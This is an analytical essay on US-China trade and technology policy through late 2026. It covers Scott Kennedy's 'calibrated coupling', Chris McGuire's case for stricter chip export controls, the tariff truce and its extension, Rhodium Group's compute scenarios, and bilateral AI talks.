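Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 15 May, while he was still flying home, Kennedy said in CSIS's *What did the Trump-Xi Summit Achieve?* (2026) that the results added up to "a grand bargain for China". He meant that China had got a lot for very little, rather than the broad settlement of differences that the phrase usually describes.

Kennedy expected China to buy more than $10 billion of farm goods and order perhaps 200 Boeing aircraft, fewer than the 500 rumoured before the summit. He thought deliveries would not start until about 2030. In return China would probably get a longer ceasefire. It also faced no new US chip controls and avoided any discussion of its industrial policy or trade imbalances. Kennedy called this return to stability a "counterrevolution", because a year earlier Washington had been trying to force fundamental change on China.

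Kennedy was relying on interviews and Trump's remarks, because neither government had yet published a full account. His judgment that China gave up little has held up well, and another CSIS commentary, *A Summit of Equals*, reached the same conclusion. The ceasefire took longer than Kennedy suggested. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society pointed out in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) that the summit had not formally extended it. When reporters asked the US trade representative about an extension, he answered, "We'll see about that". Kennedy was more careful about chips, saying he wasn't sure how long Washington's restraint would last, and it lasted six months.

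### McGuire's case against restraint

Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at CFR, called the same summit "a disastrous detente on export controls" in a collection of short assessments by NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. He wrote that the United States had imposed no new export controls on China since October 2025 and had loosened some existing ones. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept buying advanced chipmaking equipment, smuggled banned AI chips through Southeast Asia and rented computing power from data centres abroad. China still required licences for its rare earths, and the United States had no equivalent in place.

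Kennedy and McGuire agree on most of this. Both think China conceded little in May and that a freeze on new chip controls suits Beijing. McGuire wrote that the current arrangement, at best, trades the world's most advanced technologies "for a bunch of rocks". He goes further than Kennedy in wanting Washington to close the loopholes and use its own leverage, chiefly China's reliance on US technology and exposure to the dollar, until Beijing drops its rare earth controls entirely.

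His best evidence is the size of the American lead. He told the CFR briefing that Chinese AI chips are about one-eighth as good as American ones and that China makes about one-tenth as many. China therefore has a lot to lose from tighter controls, but its reluctance to buy the Nvidia chips already on offer suggests that Beijing will accept some of that loss.

Washington tried escalation in 2025 and stopped when magnets ran short. McGuire can reply that it relied on tariffs and never used its strongest tools. That may be true, but nobody knows how China would respond to them. Crebo-Rediker pointed out that the United States has also used up many of its advanced weapons in the Middle East and needs rare earths to replace them. Triolo argues that each control invites retaliation, which then does wider damage to companies and allies. He also rejects the assumption that the United States can end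 its dependence on rare earths quickly. Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) describes a dilemma in which new measures risk another round of escalation, while restraint looks like accommodation.

### Tariffs under a ceiling

In August 2026, Kennedy set out more of his own remedy in CSIS's *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, written with his colleague Claire Reade. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In July the administration had used it to announce tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 trading partners, saying they did too little to block goods made with forced labour. Small businesses and 25 US states sued. Kennedy and Reade thought the legal case for the tariffs was "not rock solid", though courts had upheld earlier uses of the law.

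China's rate was 12.5 percent, which left only 7.5 points under the 20 percent ceiling from Busan. A second investigation, into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, was under way, and Kennedy and Reade thought a credible estimate for China could easily be far above 7.5 percent. Washington might then have to choose between imposing the tariff its own analysis supported and keeping the truce.

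They also doubted that the earlier tariffs had achieved much. The US goods deficit with China fell to $202.7 billion in 2025 and was 43 percent lower in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier. But US exports to China fell 35.2 percent in 2025, many Chinese goods reached the US through Southeast Asia, and the overall US trade deficit did not shrink.

Kennedy and Reade considered whether the administration might have a cleverer plan to isolate China without breaking the truce. It could impose tariffs on every country, then offer large discounts to those that blocked rerouted Chinese goods and adopted US export controls. They thought this risky because the countries Washington needed were already angry about the tariffs and thought it hypocritical of the United States to make its own truce with Beijing. Kennedy and Reade would rather see the United States and its allies agree to prioritize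 the China problem and open their markets more to one another.

This remedy is slower than McGuire's, and the allies may not agree to it. But McGuire's also depends on them, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together supply roughly 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. Washington would struggle to keep that loophole closed for long if Japan and the Netherlands objected.

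### The extension to January 2027

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, just before Xi visited Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China confirmed its side of the extension on 9 November. The terms below come mainly from AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), while the US terms come from Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

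| Subject | On hold until 10 January 2027 | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese mineral controls | The October 2025 measures on certain rare earths and related technologies | The April 2025 licences on magnets and heavy rare earths |
| Chinese tariffs on US goods | An additional 24 percent | 10 percent |
| Chinese penalties on US firms | Measures against 11 firms on the "unreliable entities" list and 16 on the export control list | |
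| Chinese shipping measures | Port fees on US-linked ships, a supply chain investigation, and sanctions on five US-linked units of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean | |
| US measures | The extension of export controls to affiliates of listed companies, and action against China's maritime industry | The October 2022 controls |

The Washington summit also produced an agreement on US coal exports for 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Another outcome was a proposal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Kennedy and Reade had calculated that cuts of that size would cover 28.3 percent of US exports to China but only 9.7 percent of Chinese exports to the United States. The cuts would be a real gain for American exporters, but the two sides had not finalised them by November.

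China has delivered selectively on its promises. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), China was on track to buy the soybeans it had pledged for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, and its rare earth shipments remained far below their level before the 2025 escalation. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that Beijing had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once. The third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, brought no announced progress on rare earths or the truce.

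That same day, a new US chip rule took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. The rule targets remote access and smuggling through Southeast Asia, two of the loopholes McGuire had described in May. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's Treasury also negotiates the truce with China, so the negotiators may have judged that the truce would survive the rule.

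Beijing has vowed to retaliate against such curbs. AsiaOne reported that any further extension would probably wait until Trump and Xi met at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If China renews its waivers despite the new rule, McGuire will have good evidence that Washington had more room to act than it used. But companies around the world will again need Beijing's permission for a much longer list of materials if China lets the waivers lapse.

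## Kennedy's case for selective ties and continued dialogue

Decoupling means cutting most commercial and technological ties between the United States and China. American officials and analysts often used the word between 2017 and early 2023, sometimes softening it with "partial" or "managed". In March 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, instead proposed "de-risking", which means reducing particular vulnerabilities, such as technology leakage or dependence on one supplier, while keeping other ties. The Biden administration described its policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning heavy restrictions on a few technologies. In the last chapter of his 2026 report, Kennedy proposes "calibrated coupling", under which Washington would set the extent of its ties with China sector by sector, according to risk and benefit.

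Suppose a Chinese company asks to build a battery plant in the United States. Officials would handle the request differently under each approach.

| Approach | What officials would ask | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Is the company Chinese? | Refuse |
| De-risking | Would the plant create a dangerous dependence or expose sensitive data? | Allow it if they can reduce those risks |
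| Small yard, high fence | Are batteries among the few technologies they guard? | Allow it if they are not |
| Calibrated coupling | What would the country gain and risk, and which conditions would improve the balance? | Perhaps allow a joint venture in which an American partner holds the majority and receives the technology |

De-risking and calibrated coupling could easily produce the same decision. Von der Leyen also wanted to keep useful ties, and Kennedy accepts de-risking where no safeguard is good enough. His approach differs mainly in requiring officials to count what the United States would lose by refusing a tie. It could lose a lot by refusing battery partnerships, because China is well ahead and American carmakers could learn from a Chinese partner. But the risks aren't trivial either, because the Pentagon has put CATL, a large Chinese battery maker, on its list of companies linked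 to the Chinese military.

### What the United States should aim for

The Biden administration wanted "as large a lead as possible" in technology, and the second Trump administration wants "unrivaled" leadership. Kennedy replies that the United States has already lost the lead in some industries, including electric vehicles and solar power. He also thinks a lead is a poor goal on its own. A basketball team can win by two points at 8–6 or at 80–78, and he would much rather win the high-scoring game. If absolute progress matters at least as much as the margin, Washington should often reject policies that slow American companies, even when they slow Chinese ones more.

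Kennedy's definition of leadership includes frontier research, a healthy innovation system, production at scale, and wide adoption at home and abroad. Measures that help one of these can harm another. For example, tight security protects frontier research, but American laboratories also need talented people from China.

The basketball comparison works well for medicines and cars but less well for weapons, where a country may care more about its lead over a rival than about how advanced both sides are. Kennedy accepts that Washington has to slow China's military progress, so the hard cases are technologies such as AI with both civilian and military uses.

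He thinks advocates of de-risking overlook several benefits of trade. Sales to China pay for American research, and demanding Chinese customers push companies to improve their products. Companies that work in China can also see how good their competitors are. Washington also keeps some leverage, because it can threaten to withhold technology if Beijing tries economic coercion.

The leverage conflicts with Kennedy's argument that the United States should be a reliable supplier so that Chinese companies have less reason to invest in replacements. Washington becomes a less reliable supplier each time it uses its leverage, as Chinese companies learned from the ZTE ban in 2018. Kennedy's approach can preserve the leverage and discourage replacements only if Washington rarely uses that leverage.

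### Different rules for different industries

Kennedy would use industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) mainly where China has disrupted the global market, as in electric vehicles, solar and wind. He thinks it may also help in advanced chips, but he sees much less need for it in medicines and aircraft. Chinese laboratories help American drug companies by supporting clinical trials and licensing new drugs to them, so he would add only narrow safeguards, such as protection for trial data and a second source of drug ingredients.

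His most detailed advice is on cars. Like the European Union, he would base tariffs on how heavily China subsidises its cars or how far below a fair price it sells them, rather than set them high enough to block all sales. Quotas, like the one Canada adopted in January 2026, are another option. Chinese carmakers could also invest in the United States through joint ventures that American partners control. To protect drivers' data, he favours a plan by Peter Cowhey of the University of California, San Diego, which would require companies to store data locally, process it only in anonymised form and use American mapping and positioning systems.

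American carmakers would start from a stronger position than the Chinese state firms whose joint ventures left them dependent on foreign partners. Still, that history gives good reason to doubt that ownership rules alone will transfer much know-how.

Kennedy also warns against trying to match Chinese spending. He writes that the United States would have to increase its industrial policy budget tenfold as a share of GDP, although his 2019 figures elsewhere imply an increase of about four and a half times. He would rather the United States copy smaller countries that support a few priorities, set clear criteria and pay only companies that can show they will use the money well. Some of that money could go to technologies China has not yet prioritized, such as chips made from materials other than silicon.

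### Openness in technical standards

Kennedy recommends "vigilant openness" in setting technical standards, which means letting Chinese companies take part while watching for abuse. Technical standards are shared specifications that allow, for example, one company's phone to work on another company's network. Companies and governments negotiate them in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

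Chinese participants have sometimes abused the standards process by flooding standards bodies with proposals and trying to influence the choice of committee leaders. But Kennedy found no case in which China had forced a domestic standard on an international body. When Chinese participants seemed to dominate the ITU, Western companies turned to rival bodies, and the ITU had to work to regain its credibility.

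Kennedy cites the treatment of Huawei as evidence that exclusion backfires. When the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the restrictions also covered work on standards. The IEEE, an engineers' association, stopped Huawei employees from editing or reviewing its publications, while the Wi-Fi Alliance, the Bluetooth Special Interest Group and the SD Association suspended the company. All four reversed these decisions within days. But the US government didn't issue looser guidance until 2022, with more in 2024, and in the meantime some Western companies held back from standards meetings because they feared penalties.

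Huawei calculated that exclusion would leave it 6 to 18 months behind its competitors. In 2019 it began developing NearLink, a wireless technology that could replace Bluetooth and possibly Wi-Fi. It developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, whose latest versions ran on 36 million devices by late 2025. Chinese companies also set up new standards groups in Shenzhen, partly to stay outside US jurisdiction.

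NearLink supports Kennedy's argument better than HarmonyOS does. Huawei needed a new operating system because Google had cut its new phones off from the Play Store, YouTube and Gmail, and membership in standards bodies wouldn't have restored them. NearLink may fail, however. In 2003, China tried to impose its own alternative to Wi-Fi but gave up after almost the whole industry opposed it, including Lenovo, a leading Chinese computer maker. So far, the evidence shows that one threatened company prepared alternatives and that the global system has not split.

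Even so, this is the strongest part of his advice, because openness carries little risk. Participants told him that companies don't bring their secrets to standards meetings. He also wants Washington to give visiting experts visas faster, since several standards bodies have started holding more of their meetings outside the United States.

### Separating military from civilian use

Beijing's military-civil fusion policy aims to strengthen the armed forces with commercial technology. Kennedy concludes that it probably hasn't improved Chinese weapons much, partly because military authorities and private companies distrust each other. He makes exceptions for AI, satellites, reusable rockets and drones, where commercial companies have probably contributed a good deal. The exception for AI weakens any argument that the chip controls are out of proportion to the military risk.

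Kennedy doesn't dispute individual names on the Entity List, since officials often choose them using classified intelligence. He is more critical of restrictions on whole classes of technology. Officials have moved the 2022 chip thresholds several times because the frontier advanced, American companies designed chips that fell just under the limits, and Chinese chips improved. He also objects to applying US rules to foreign companies, which angers allies and gave Beijing a model for its October 2025 rare earth rules.

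Kennedy also thinks Washington keeps too many lists of companies. In January 2025 the Pentagon and the Treasury each listed roughly 130 companies with military ties (the Pentagon's figure includes subsidiaries). The Pentagon's list mostly embarrassed the companies on it, while the Treasury's barred Americans from buying the publicly traded securities of companies on it. Kennedy suggests merging the lists or putting one body in charge of them all.

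Kennedy proposes on-site inspections, tracking tools in chips and closer monitoring of supply chains for technology that Washington allows China to buy. These measures could help officials find diverted chips, but they are much less useful for showing how a legitimate buyer uses its chips, because the same data centre can train models for both a hospital and an army.

### Can officials calibrate this finely?

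Kennedy's best evidence against de-risking also counts against his own proposal, calibrated coupling. The Biden administration meant to restrict only a "small yard" of technologies, but its restrictions spread from the most advanced chips to legacy chips and then to the entire car industry. Kennedy blames poor initial choices, the ways companies adapted, and retaliation between the two governments. Officials practising calibrated coupling would face the same pressures and have many more decisions to make.

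Each of those decisions also gives companies something to lobby for. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau responsible. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers. The department put it on the Entity List only on 23 November, after the scandal had become public.

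Kennedy's 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article called for measurable goals, cost-benefit analysis and work with allies. With a published goal, outsiders could tell when a restriction had failed or was no longer needed. But his 2026 chapter sets no such goal for any particular technology, so two officials who disagreed about a sale could both cite it. He says that Trump's TikTok deal and the approval of some Nvidia chip sales could be viewed as calibrated coupling, and that critics could equally call them self-serving or unworkable.

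Kennedy has useful evidence about allies from interviews with officials in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The officials shared American worries about Chinese military technology but opposed a strategy of only decoupling or de-risking. Officials from several countries said, without prompting, that they wanted to remain "indispensable" to China as suppliers. They would probably prefer his approach to a stricter one, but a government that wants to be indispensable also has a reason to keep selling what Washington withholds. Kennedy thinks the Trump administration has made agreement with allies harder by imposing steep tariffs on them and by criticising Canada for admitting some Chinese electric vehicles while the administration made its own deals with Beijing.

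### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how two policies on AI chips would affect the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese companies. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its rules against smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The figures below show how many times more computing power the United States would have.

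| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The transactional scenario is closer to what Kennedy wants, though he would object to making policy deal by deal. Strict enforcement produces a bigger American lead in every column, which at first sight weakens his case.

But Kennedy believes that US policy affects how quickly Chinese chipmaking grows. If he is right, and it grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under continued access, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then have cost the United States Chinese revenue without widening its lead that year. If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same pace under either policy, strict enforcement clearly gives the larger lead. His theory therefore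 has to be almost entirely right just to produce a tie in 2030, and Beijing's reluctance to buy the Nvidia chips on offer suggests that access has less effect than he hopes.

The 2027 figures favour strict enforcement in any case. How much that matters depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If AI models can soon build their successors without human help, and the first country to do so gains a decisive lead, a large advantage in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens by 2030. If the effects of recursive self-improvement arrive gradually, Kennedy's concern with long-term dependence and revenue deserves more weight. The ratios measure only the American lead, and Kennedy cares at least as much about how far American technology advances.

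Rhodium Group thinks a "muddled path" between the two is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. It also concludes that either policy would first require Washington to stop chip smuggling and unregulated remote access. Calibrated coupling would require this too, since officials can't adjust a flow of chips they don't control.

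### Scholarly exchange

Kennedy's approach requires good information about what Chinese companies can do, and he has worked to maintain the contacts that provide it. According to a notice on China-US Focus, his long research visit to China in 2022 was the first by anyone from a Washington think tank since the pandemic began. That November he discussed the trip at CSIS with Wang Jisi of Peking University, one of China's leading experts on relations with the United States. The two have also worked together to revive scholarly exchange. Kennedy also hosts a podcast, *China Field Notes*.

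Visits like these can correct mistakes on both sides, though they can't replace negotiations. Kennedy has repeatedly found in interviews that companies often don't follow the plans set out in Chinese policy documents. A Washington analyst who relies on those documents may assume that they do.

### Official talks and AI

He is less impressed by official dialogue. When the two governments planned a board of trade and a board of investment in May 2026, he told a CSIS panel that the boards were "mostly old wine, new bottles". He compared the board of trade to committees that earlier administrations ran under other names. He also described a planned AI safety protocol as basically an extension of an agreement from the Biden years.

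Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador on the same panel, agreed that such bodies had existed before but saw a difference in purpose. Earlier ones were meant to open the Chinese market, while this one would explicitly manage trade and check that both sides kept their promises.

By September Kennedy expected more from the AI talks. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) lists a video of 14 September in which he and his colleague Ilaria Mazzocco discussed why AI safeguards could be central to Xi's visit to Washington. Four days later, Kennedy's *The U.S.-China Summit* (2026) argued that the meeting would probably extend the period of stability but that its ambitions were far too limited for the problems facing the world. He saw this as a growing vacuum of global leadership.

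The results largely supported his view. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes one item on AI and another on two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Under the AI item, the governments would hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

In the White House's version, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI. A more serious problem is that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). One government could therefore treat an escaped AI agent as an emergency while the other treated it as a private company's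 problem.

Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new commitment fits Kennedy's description of an extension, though it covers many more decisions. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders were warm toward each other but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.
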